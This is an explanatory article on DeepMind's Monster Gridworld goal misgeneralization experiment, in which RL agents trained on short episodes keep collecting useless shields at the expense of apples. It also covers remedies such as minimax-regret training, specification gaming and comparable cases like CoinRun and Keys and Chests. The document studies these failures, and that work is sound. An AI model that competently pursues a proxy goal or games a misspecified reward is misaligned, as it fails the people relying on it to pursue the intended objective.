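# The Monster Gridworld: an agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone

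## What is the Monster Gridworld, and what was it built to show?

The Monster Gridworld is a small computer game in which a program learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, then kept collecting them after all the monsters were gone and shields had no use. It still collected apples, the only things in the game that earn it points, but fewer than it could have. Shah, Varma and colleagues, all at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, described the game and the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The laboratory announced the paper on 7 October 2022 in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues.

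The paper is about how a learning system can end up pursuing the wrong goal even though its designers scored it correctly throughout training. Readers need a few machine learning terms to follow the argument, and the game illustrates all of them.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions that bring more reward. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. At every step it observes its surroundings, makes a move and receives a numerical reward. In this game, the reward is +1 for an apple and −1 for a hit from a monster when the agent has no shield. The training algorithm makes moves more likely when reward tends to follow them. After enough games, the agent has a policy, which is a learned rule that turns what it observes into an action. Here the policy is a neural network.

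One run of the Monster Gridworld is called an episode, and it ends after a fixed number of steps. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, compare episodes to plays of a game or trips through a maze, each of which starts afresh regardless of what happened in the one before. The length of an episode matters because training only adds up reward within an episode. If every training episode stops at step 25, what a policy would have done on step 26 makes no difference to training.

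The agent of most interest in the paper trained on 25-step episodes and then played 200-step ones. Monsters are nearly always present early in an episode, but late in a long one there are often none left, because the agent has destroyed them. The agent then faces a situation it hardly ever saw in training, even though the rules, grid and scoring are the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. Shah and colleagues list as a new feature of their examples that running the agent for longer is enough to produce the shift.

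### The rules

The board is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with the agent, 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent sees the whole board as four 14-by-14 layers of zeros and ones, one each for the agent, the monsters, the shields and the apples. It also receives the number of shields it is holding. The monster layer is all zeros once the last monster is gone, so the agent's input always shows whether any monsters remain.

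| Event | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up an apple | +1 | None beyond the reward |
| The agent picks up a shield | 0 | It holds one more shield, up to 10 |
| A monster reaches an agent without a shield | −1 | The monster stays on the board |
| A monster reaches an agent with a shield | 0 | The monster disappears, and so does one shield |

The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance every turn of moving twice. A monster therefore averages 1.2 squares a turn to the agent's one, and gains about five squares on a fleeing agent over 25 steps. Rohin Shah, replying to a reader under the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, recalled that in an early version the agent learned to run around the grid and ignore the shields, and that the team stopped this by making the monsters faster than the agent. Shah wrote from memory and warned that some of the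 details were probably wrong, but the monsters' greater speed matches the rule in the paper.

The paper does not state whether new apples and shields appear when the agent takes the old ones. It gives the counts of five only as what the board holds "initially". New shields must appear, because destroying all five monsters uses up as many shields as the board held at the start, yet the agent goes on collecting more. It is less certain that new apples appear. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion at a summer school, describes both apples and shields as popping "in and out of existence", which fits. But the same post wrongly says that monsters destroy an unshielded agent, which in fact loses a point and plays on.

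### Five steps of one game

The paper includes a short excerpt from a sample episode. At step 10, the agent has no shield, all five monsters are closing in, and the reward is −1. The same happens at step 11. At step 12, the monsters move twice before the agent does, and it loses 2 points. The agent then picks up a shield. At step 13, it uses the shield on a monster, which removes both and leaves four monsters, for a reward of 0. At step 14, it picks up another shield, and the reward is again 0.

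The agent lost four points in three steps, and none of those hits removed a monster. A monster that hits an unshielded agent stays where it was and can hit again on the next turn, whereas a shield removes it permanently. In this sample, four of the five monsters are still there at step 14 of 25, more than halfway through the episode.

### What a shield is worth

In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto distinguish a state's immediate reward from its value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. A state with no immediate reward can still have high value because of the rewards that usually follow it. For example, picking up a shield always gives a reward of 0, but the value of having one depends on the monsters.

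Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monster is chasing the agent and would hit it three more times before the episode ends, taking 1 point each time. If the agent has a shield, the first contact takes no points and removes the monster, so the shield saves 3 points. An apple at the same distance brings 1 point, so the agent should go for the shield. Once the monsters are gone, the shield saves nothing, while the apple still brings 1 point.

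More generally, if a monster would land *h* more hits before the episode ends, a shield to use against it is worth *h* and an apple is worth 1, so at equal distances the agent does better to collect the shield first whenever *h* is greater than 1. As the end of the episode approaches, *h* shrinks, and with two steps left a nearby apple may be the better choice even if monsters remain. Each monster uses up only one shield, so an agent that holds two shields and faces two monsters gains nothing from a third. The agent can carry ten shields, but five monsters can use up only five, so the other five could never help it.

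Shah and colleagues describe the best policy more simply, and in enough detail for this experiment, as focusing on shields while there are monsters and on apples when there are none. Collecting shields is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only as a means to something else, while collecting apples is a terminal goal, pursued for its own sake.

The game was built to show how training can blur that difference. According to Shah's comment, the team knew from the beginning that it wanted an agent that needs shields in its training episodes and keeps collecting them over longer stretches "because shields were way more important during training". Over 25 steps, a policy of putting shields first while monsters are present and a policy of always putting shields first will make nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favor one over the other. The two policies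 behave differently on a board without monsters, but short episodes contain very few such boards.

### Goal misgeneralization and the failures it resembles

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system trained with correct feedback stays competent in new situations but acts towards an unintended goal. In an extreme case on a board without monsters, the agent would walk straight from one shield to the next and take an apple only if no shield was within reach. It would navigate as well as before, but towards the wrong objects. The definition concerns behaviour. Shah and colleagues add a formal test to it, but they do not require that anything inside the network represent a goal. Later authors use the term in much the same way. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) applies it to an agent that performs competently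 but pursues unintended goals on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops acting competently in new situations. Once the monsters were gone, the agent would wander or get stuck in a corner, and would pick up little of anything. Agents in an early version of the gridworld may have come close to this even in training. Shah recalled that they seemed to move somewhat randomly, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route gained them little. The paper gives a clear example from another environment, a 3D world in which an agent visits coloured spheres. When the researchers flipped that agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

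Shah and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially much worse than this kind of breakdown, because an agent that does nothing coherent usually scores around zero, while one that competently does the wrong thing can score far below zero. The Monster Gridworld does not illustrate this point well. Once the monsters are gone, nothing on the board can lower the agent's score, and an agent that collects a surplus shield misses only the apple it might have picked up in the meantime.

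Specification gaming is harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralization because the two can produce identical behaviour. In specification gaming, the system scores well on a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the underlying problem "goal misspecification", meaning that the goal developers or users give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. Suppose the gridworld's designers had also given the agent a reward of +2 for every shield, hoping to speed up learning. An agent that chose shields over apples on a board without monsters would then be doing exactly what they had rewarded.

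Designers commonly reward means along with ends to speed up learning, according to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They construct an example in which this goes very badly. An agent must pass through an intermediate state, where its reward is −1, to reach a goal with a large reward *M*, and then faces a long wait before it can try again. If the designers instead set the reward for the intermediate state to as little as *M*/20, and the wait is long enough, the policy that scores highest under their reward stays in that state forever. Under the true reward, it receives −1 on every step, which is the worst average possible in the example. Rewarding shields would probably do less damage in the gridworld, where the agent faces no such wait after picking up an apple.

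A video of the agent is not enough to tell whether it shows specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. That also depends on whether the reward matches what the designers intended. In the Monster Gridworld it does, because they wanted the agent to collect apples and avoid attacks, and only apples and attacks change its score. Shields are useful but earn no reward, which is consistent with standard advice. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn against using reward to teach an agent how to do its task. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces at the cost of the game. Shields, like captured pieces, are a means to the goal. A policy that earned as much reward as possible over 200 steps would collect shields while they were useful and ignore them afterwards,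 without needing a reward for shields.

The designers deliberately chose the 25-step episodes, but a bad choice of episodes is a different kind of fault from a bad choice of reward and has a different remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later document from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, which several goals fit on the training data even though they differ on new data. The short episodes left the specification underspecified. Every reward the agent received in them was correct, including the zero for each shield and the +1 for each apple, but there were too few boards without monsters to rule out a policy that puts shields first whether or not there are monsters.

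## What did the agents do, and why did longer training cure it?

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, while the 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. Every agent had at least 3 billion steps of training, so the improvement came from longer episodes, not more practice.

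### The training and the test

All the agents learned with V-MPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepMind. It learns to estimate how much reward usually follows from each situation, finds the actions that did better than the estimate, and changes the policy by a limited amount to make those actions more likely (Song, Abdolmaleki et al., *V-MPO*, 2019).

For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They trained each agent until its performance stopped improving. Three billion steps make 120 million episodes of 25 steps or 15 million of 200, so the 25-step agents played far more episodes than the others.

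The researchers then dropped the best and worst agents for each training length and ran each of the other eight through 100 episodes of 200 steps. They also ran a randomly moving agent for comparison. Dropping the extremes keeps one unusual training run from shifting the average, but it also hides some of the variation between agents. The published curves show only averages with 95% confidence bands, so a middling average could come from eight agents with a moderate preference for shields, or from a few with a strong preference and several with none.

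### More shields, fewer apples

The paper plots the results over a test episode but doesn't give the numbers behind the curves, so the size of the gap can be described only in words. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents "in the middle of the spectrum" between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only while there are monsters. Their video captions fit this description, saying that the 25-step agent "doesn't switch completely" to apples once the monsters are gone, whereas the 100-step agent switches "almost exclusively". The researchers cherry-picked these clips, though they also posted randomly selected ones. The averaged curves are better evidence than either set of clips.

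Once the monsters are gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents pick up shields at roughly the rate of the random agent. That rate is a better baseline than zero. Shields are worthless at that point but harmless, so an agent that sought only apples would have no reason to avoid one in its path and would pick up some by accident. The random agent neither seeks nor avoids shields, so its rate gives an idea of how many.

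A rough calculation suggests that the standard is, if anything, strict. If the board always holds five shields on its 196 squares, an agent that steps onto a fresh square every turn will land on a shield by chance about once in 39 steps. A random walker should find fewer, because it keeps returning to squares it has already cleared. An agent that heads straight for apples and still collects no more shields than the random walker is probably not looking for them.

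### Why the shield habit forms, and why longer episodes remove it

Over 25 steps, always putting shields first earns nearly as much as putting them first only while monsters remain. The 25-step agents could have been trained to distinguish the two policies from their rewards, since they earned points for apples and never for shields. But V-MPO only makes some actions more likely than others in the situations that come up, without inferring what the designers wanted. A network that has learned to go for shields on nearly every board it sees may well do the same on a board it has rarely seen.

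The pressure to correct the habit is also weak. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one short episode in 50 ends with five steps on a board without monsters, and that the agent misses one apple by going for a shield there. The habit then lowers its score by an average of 0.02 points per episode. In the sample game, by comparison, the agent lost four points in three steps because it had no shield.

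In a 200-step test, the 25-step agent's skill with shields hurts its performance, because the more monsters it destroys, the more likely it is to eliminate them all. Once the monsters are gone, it still navigates well but keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples.

Longer episodes contain many more boards without monsters, each with more time left to play. If the monsters are gone by step 60 of a 200-step episode, the agent has 140 steps in which every detour to a shield may mean one fewer apple. The habit then substantially lowers the agent's reward in ordinary training games, so training removes it.

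Shah and colleagues attribute the cure to the boards without monsters, but longer episodes also give the agent practice at playing past step 25, which might have mattered on its own. Unfamiliar length alone does not seem to produce surplus shields, though, because the 100-step agents played 100 steps more in the test than they had practised and still matched the 200-step agents. Shah and colleagues do not report a more direct check, which would keep the episodes at 25 steps and start some of them without monsters.

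They conclude more generally that more varied training data can prevent goal misgeneralization, and they found the same in CoinRun, a platform game, when they varied the position of the coin. But they note that this remedy is difficult because designers have to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. That was easy in the gridworld because the designers had left out the relevant situation on purpose.

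### How much tuning the result took

On the forum where the team discussed its paper, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing" (*All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*). Shah replied that, for the Monster Gridworld, the team knew from the start what failure it wanted to show and had to "play around with the setup quite a bit" to get results as clean as the published ones.

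The early agents that ran from the monsters or moved somewhat at random would have spoiled the demonstration. An agent that can outrun the monsters has little need for shields, so training gives it no reason to form a habit of collecting them. An agent that moves about half at random isn't competent enough to pursue a wrong goal well, so if it collected too many shields, that would look like a capability failure. Shah thought the team had probably dealt with the random movement by putting fewer apples and shields on the board or by enlarging it.

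The published result is still real, because the reward was correct and the 25-step agents still collected too many shields. But it is poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is. Shah also recalled many ideas that never worked well enough to publish. In one, the team expected a language model that summarized news articles to invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour looked more like general oddness than competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The paper calls for more systematic work, such as changing features in the test that never vary in training and counting how many of the changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

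### How common the missing situations must be

The gridworld results show only roughly how much variety is enough. Episodes of 25 steps were too short and episodes of 100 were long enough, but Shah and colleagues tried no lengths in between and do not report what share of training steps took place without monsters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured such a threshold directly in three other gridworlds.

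In each game, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. A level is one layout of the maze and its contents. Besides the true goal, which the reward matches, each game has a proxy goal that leads to much the same behaviour on most training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can score below the best possible on the true goal. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

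Their theory explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training ends with a policy whose average score is within some margin ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that follows the proxy goal on those levels and plays perfectly on all others loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training could end with this policy, though the proof does not show that it will.

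Minimax regret training, the remedy studied here, minimizes a policy's regret on whatever mixture of levels is worst for it. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the policy's score there. A policy might lose 0.8 points on every distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average loss is 0.008, which ordinary training may leave uncorrected. On the worst mixture, which consists entirely of distinguishing levels, its regret is 0.8.

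Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. Because the agent sees the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level. The guarantee requires that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them.

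Real training methods only approximate this. Those in the study store the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short and train it on them more often. One method, ACCEL, also adds altered copies of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with domain randomization, the ordinary practice of drawing levels at random from a fixed mixture.

| Game | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
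|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The regret-based methods generally needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible score on each level, did well in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

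Keys and Chests is the closest of the three to the Monster Gridworld. Opening a chest earns +1 and uses up a key, while a key earns nothing by itself, so keys are a means to reward, as shields are. An agent trained with few keys and many chests tended to collect more keys than it could use when keys were plentiful. The remedy, ACCEL, did worse than ordinary training in this game when it had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the highest score the agent had reached there. With only three chests in the maze, the agent seldom got a high score by luck, so ACCEL underestimated both the best possible score and the regret on the levels the agent most needed to practise.

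Training for longer helped less than training on more distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. This is consistent with the Monster Gridworld, where agents trained on short episodes for 3 billion steps still kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

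The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to these games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish conspicuous, with six layers of the agent's input showing its position and only one showing the cheese. When they gave the dish a single layer too, ordinary training worked fairly well even at small shares. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends partly on how easily it can learn the wrong goal.

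The one change needed to apply regret-based training to the Monster Gridworld would be to let some episodes start without monsters. The mazes are distinguishing or not from the first step, whereas a board without monsters normally appears partway through an episode, and only if the agent has played well. A method that picked starting boards by regret should then choose monster-free boards more often for an agent with the shield habit, because the habit makes it collect fewer apples there. It could not do so if no such board was ever available. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues left distinguishing levels out of training altogether, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization only in a version whose edits could create them.

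## Did the agent really learn a wrong goal?

Nobody disputes that the 25-step agents collected too many shields and too few apples. Shah and colleagues go further and say the agents learned a wrong goal, using a definition that concerns only behaviour. The agents probably meet that definition, but the paper doesn't test one of its clauses, and another fits the agents loosely enough that the word "goal" needs some defending.

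### What the definition requires

The definition counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning can be a short run of extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. A goal is a task that the model's behaviour can be viewed as solving without any tuning. By this definition, a policy that reliably picks up shields has the goal of picking up shields, even if nothing in the network amounts to a desire for them.

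So a case counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable, in this sense, of the intended task while its behaviour fits another goal.

Shah and colleagues turned this into three working conditions for the examples in their paper. The model has to behave badly in the new setting after behaving well in training. It has to keep skills that an observer can see. Finally, it has to score near the best possible on some non-trivial task, which they attribute to it as its goal. Without the word "non-trivial", every policy would meet this last condition, since every policy scores perfectly at the task of doing exactly what it does.

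### How well the 25-step agent fits

The agent's behaviour in the new setting is bad in that it earns less reward than it could. This is easier to show here than in many systems, because the reward is a fixed rule and anyone can work out what any move on any board would have earned. If people had graded the agent by hand, someone would have to guess their grades for moves they never saw. The agent does still collect apples, though, and the definition sets no threshold for how large a shortfall must be to count as bad, so in practice the 200-step agents serve as the standard.

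The retained skill is also visible, since the 25-step agents collect shields faster than the randomly moving agent does.

Shah and colleagues name the misgeneralized goal "collect apples and shields", but the agent's behavior fits the idea of a learned wrong goal only loosely. If the agent always preferred shields, its goal would be easy to state and check. Instead, the 25-step agent, in the middle of their spectrum, has a mixed record, and the goal's name describes that mixture.

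### Does "collect apples and shields" explain anything?

An agent can score near the best possible on a task only if the task has a definite score, and "collect apples and shields" doesn't specify how much each object counts. Suppose an apple counts 1 and a shield counts *w*. On a board without monsters, *w* = 0 is the intended goal, a very large *w* means always going for shields, and every mixture in between corresponds roughly to some value of *w*. Because *w* can be adjusted after seeing what the agent collects, almost any ratio of shields to apples will fit, so a fit doesn't yet explain the agent's behavior.

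Saying that the agent values a shield at *w* points and an apple at 1 could explain its behavior if the same *w* also predicted choices that weren't used to fit it. Suppose an agent considers only the next pickup and picks whichever object gives the most points per step. It should choose a shield at distance *d*ₛ over an apple at distance *d*ₐ whenever *w*/*d*ₛ is greater than 1/*d*ₐ, that is, whenever *d*ₛ is less than *w* × *d*ₐ. Researchers could estimate *w* from half of one agent's choices and use it to predict the other half.

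The agent could fail such a test. If *w* = 1 and there is an apple 2 squares away and a shield 8 squares away, the agent should take the apple every time. A policy that effectively chose between apples and shields at random, with equal odds, would go to the distant shield half the time, but it might still collect a similar mixture over a whole episode. The published curves show only the average number of each object the agents collected, so they can't distinguish the two policies.

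The goal "collect apples and shields" could mean holding shields or walking onto them, and the number of shields the agent holds would be another good way to check which. The agent can carry at most ten, so on a board without monsters it will eventually be full if it keeps collecting. A policy aimed at holding shields would then turn to apples, while one aimed at walking onto shields would keep going to them.

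Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on an agent trained in CoinRun, where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the end, which fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall". They then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, so that the two goals would lead to different behaviour. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and went through it every time, which is strong evidence for "move right". The Monster Gridworld paper contains no comparable test of "collect apples and shields".

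Shah and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralization does not predict how a system will behave, and that behaviour does not reveal a unique objective. The result can also be described without the word "goal", as a habit that short episodes did little to correct. This description includes the cause and assumes less. The word "goal" adds a claim about competence, that the agent collects surplus shields by walking to them efficiently rather than by moving aimlessly. The published evidence supports that claim, but not the claim that the agent has one stable preference that would carry over to other boards.

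### The objection that this is a capability failure

A commenter on the team's forum post about the paper thought the examples looked like capability failures. The commenter wrote that in the first one, the environment suddenly changes and the AI cannot learn and adapt to the change, so "of course it fails".

The commenter's first example is probably the Monster Gridworld. The second involves trees and the third a language model, and Rohin Shah listed the experiments in that order in the same thread, starting with the Monster Gridworld. But the laboratory's announcement, by Shah and colleagues, opens with a different case, in which an agent has learned to follow an expert and the researchers replace the expert with one that visits places in the wrong order. "Suddenly changes" describes that swap better than it describes the gridworld, where the agent itself removes the monsters one at a time.

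The objection that this is a capability failure has some force. The researchers fixed the policy before the test, so an agent that misses apples on a monster-free board can't learn from missing them. One reply is that the agent still finds and reaches objects as the task requires, and only its choice among them is poor. An ordinary capability failure would impair its movement too.

A critic could answer that choosing what to collect is also a skill. Playing well requires responding to the absence of monsters, and perhaps the 25-step agents never learned to. Their input shows an empty monster layer, but a network can receive information without having learned to use it. The agents partially switch to apples late in the test, which might be a response to the empty layer. But by then an agent may have a stock of shields, and in training an agent with plenty of shields had less need of another,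 so the policy might be responding to its stock and hardly to the missing monsters. Starting the agent on a monster-free board with no shields would separate the two explanations.

A stronger reply is that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires the model to be capable of the intended task. If the 25-step agent lacked that capability, the case would not count as goal misgeneralization. The commenter's complaint about adaptation is close to the definition's test for that capability, which is how fast the agent would improve if it were allowed to learn.

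Shah and colleagues do not report running that test on these agents. It would mean giving a trained 25-step agent further practice on boards without monsters, counting the steps until it collects apples as well as a 200-step agent does, and comparing that count with a new network's. The 100-step and 200-step agents show that the same kind of network can learn the intended behaviour with different training, but that is little evidence of what the 25-step agent could do after a small adjustment.

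The 25-step agent could probably be tuned quickly to play well on monster-free boards, because it already walks to apples and further training would mostly have to change which object it heads for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new network needs 500 million steps to play these boards well. If the 25-step agent needs 5 million, it clearly had the capability, but if it needs 300 million, the answer depends on what "quickly" means, and Shah and colleagues call the notion of quick tuning thorny.

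### Habit, outdated estimate or goal

Another objection is that the agent is skilled but has no goal. On this view, it only has a habit of walking to shields, and a habit can continue after it stops being useful without the agent pursuing anything.

This objection doesn't refute the paper's claim, because the paper's definition of a goal doesn't exclude habits. A habit that gets the agent to shields efficiently from wherever it stands can be viewed as solving the task of collecting shields, which is all the definition requires. The objection is stronger against what the word "goal" tends to suggest, which is a system that represents an outcome and works out how to bring it about. The gridworld is poorly suited to showing that the agent does this, because the agent's input has no layer for walls or other obstacles. On a monster-free board, a rule as simple as "step towards the nearest shield"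 produces the same path as a plan to get one.

Part of the dispute is about what reward does to an agent. The training algorithm used reward to adjust the agent's policy, but the paper does not list reward among the agent's inputs. The trained policy may or may not seek reward in situations that training did not cover. This is a reason to doubt that the agent was trained to want reward and then went wrong by wanting shields.

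How far trained agents seek reward is contested, and the Monster Gridworld can't settle the question. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, describes a disagreement between two writers known there as TurnTrout and gwern. TurnTrout argues that the conclusion that agents seek reward rests on premises too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful future systems, while gwern holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward.

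A variant of the objection is that the agent has the right goal but a wrong estimate. Perhaps it still aims for apples and safety, but collects shields because of an outdated estimate that they will save it points. An agent that overrated the danger in this way would collect surplus shields, just as one that valued shields for their own sake would. It may never be possible to distinguish the two from behaviour on ordinary boards, because either a wrong goal or bad information can always explain poor performance.

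This agent, however, has separate outputs for estimating future reward and choosing moves. The estimate guides V-MPO during training, but after training the policy alone picks the moves. An inflated estimate of what shields are worth could have helped form the habit of collecting them, but it would not affect the agent's moves during the test.

### A test for goal-seeking

Langosco and colleagues offer a way to make the question of habit or goal precise. They adapt a method that compares two explanations of a path. On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something seeking a goal. On the "device" explanation, it comes from a fixed rule that maps what is immediately in view to a move. Neither the goal nor the rule is known beforehand, so the method averages over many of each:

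*p*(path | agent) = Σ *p*(path | goal) × *p*(goal)

*p*(path | device) = Σ *p*(path | rule) × *p*(rule)

Under their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. If it earns little reward but the device explanation makes its paths more probable, it shows a capability failure.

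Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 gridworld. The candidate goals were the reachable squares, all equally likely at the outset. The candidate rules depended only on whether the square directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Both explanations allowed for some random moves. They then generated four kinds of path and scored them. In the table, a lower misfit (the negative logarithm of the path's probability) means a better explanation.

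| Path | Misfit as agent | Misfit as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four paths as intended. It classed the path to the old position as goal-seeking, even though it led to the wrong place, and the half-random path as a device. But Langosco and colleagues wrote these paths specifically to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the result does more to validate the arithmetic than to show how trained networks behave. They also warn that a sensible set of candidate goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

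For the Monster Gridworld, the candidate goals would have to be something like the mixtures of apples and shields above, one for each value of *w*, because single squares would not work. The choice of rules would matter even more. A rule based only on the square ahead can't take an agent straight to a shield six squares away, so an agent that goes straight there will look goal-seeking. But if rules can use the whole board, "step towards the nearest shield" is one of them, and the same path could then pass as the behaviour of a device. The method's answer therefore depends on what one is prepared to call a mere rule, which is also what people arguing about habits and goals disagree on.

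### Two parts, two proxies

Even when it makes sense to say an agent has goals, it may have more than one. Langosco and colleagues separately examined their CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had wrongly learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

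The actor had learned something different from the critic. In the levels with a passable wall, the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall. If the actor had matched the critic, the agent would have stayed there or come back, but it kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even in an agent whose critic had learned the true value of every situation.

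Shah and colleagues report neither an agents-and-devices comparison nor a study of the value estimates for the Monster Gridworld agents. Studying the value estimates would be simple. On a board with no monsters, holding five shields is worth the same as holding none, so a correct critic would give the same estimate in both cases. If the 25-step agent's critic did so, collecting surplus shields would be a fault of the policy alone. If its estimate were higher with five shields, training would have left the agent with an outdated value estimate as well as a habit of collecting them.

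## How does it compare with other examples of misgeneralization?

The Monster Gridworld combines two features that other examples rarely share. The agent treats a means as a goal, since shields are useful only for surviving monsters. It also causes the change that exposes this mistake, because it destroys the monsters and then keeps playing.

| Example | What the system wrongly pursues | Is that a means to the intended goal? | What changes after training |
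|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Shields as well as apples | Yes | The agent has destroyed the monsters |
| Keys and Chests | More keys than it can use | Yes | Researchers supply more keys than chests |
| CoinRun | The right-hand end of the level | No, it is only where the coin used to be | Researchers move the coin |
| Tree Gridworld | Chopping trees as fast as possible | No, chopping earns the reward | The agent has cut down most of the trees |
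| Gopher doing sums | Asking a question before answering | Yes | The sum contains no unknowns |
| Following a partner | The partner's route | Yes | Researchers bring in a misleading partner |
| InstructGPT (uncertain) | Informative answers, even to harmful requests | No, being informative is part of the goal | Users ask for harmful help |

### Keys and Chests

The most similar example is Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019 and Langosco and colleagues later built and ran. Each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward, as in the later version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. Training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes have twice as many keys as chests.

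With *k* keys and *c* chests, the agent can open at most as many chests as the smaller of the two numbers. In training *c* = 2*k*, so every key can open a chest, but in the test *k* = 2*c*, so half the keys are useless. A sensible agent would therefore stop collecting keys once it held as many as there were closed chests. It would never reach that point in training, because even after picking up all *k* keys and opening *j* chests, it would hold only *k* − *j* keys, with 2*k* − *j* chests still closed. An agent that takes every key therefore behaves the same in training as one that takes only the keys it can use.

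Shields are like the keys in Keys and Chests, because another shield helps only while the agent holds fewer shields than there are monsters left. But the 25-step agents saw a few boards without monsters, so their training contained a little evidence against collecting surplus shields, while training in Keys and Chests contained none against collecting surplus keys.

Barnett expected the agent to spend all its time on keys in the test and earn nothing, but the actual failure was milder. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, and Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". If such an agent eventually opens every chest, it loses only time. In the Monster Gridworld, a detour to a useless shield can make the agent miss an apple.

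Occasionally the agent did worse. It left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This suggests a strong attraction to keys, but also some incompetence. The Monster Gridworld agents could hardly make the same mistake, because they receive their stock of shields as a number, not as objects on the board.

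Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go for keys partly because it succeeds more often at collecting keys than at opening chests. That explanation fits shields less well, because the board starts with as many apples as shields. Shields mattered more in training because the agent lost so many points when a monster caught it without one.

Barnett had hoped the game would demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to run its own search for ways to achieve some objective. The result doesn't show that, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim it does. A simple habit of walking to keys would be enough to produce the behavior. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. A similar comparison in the Monster Gridworld could measure how strongly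 the 25-step agents prefer shields.

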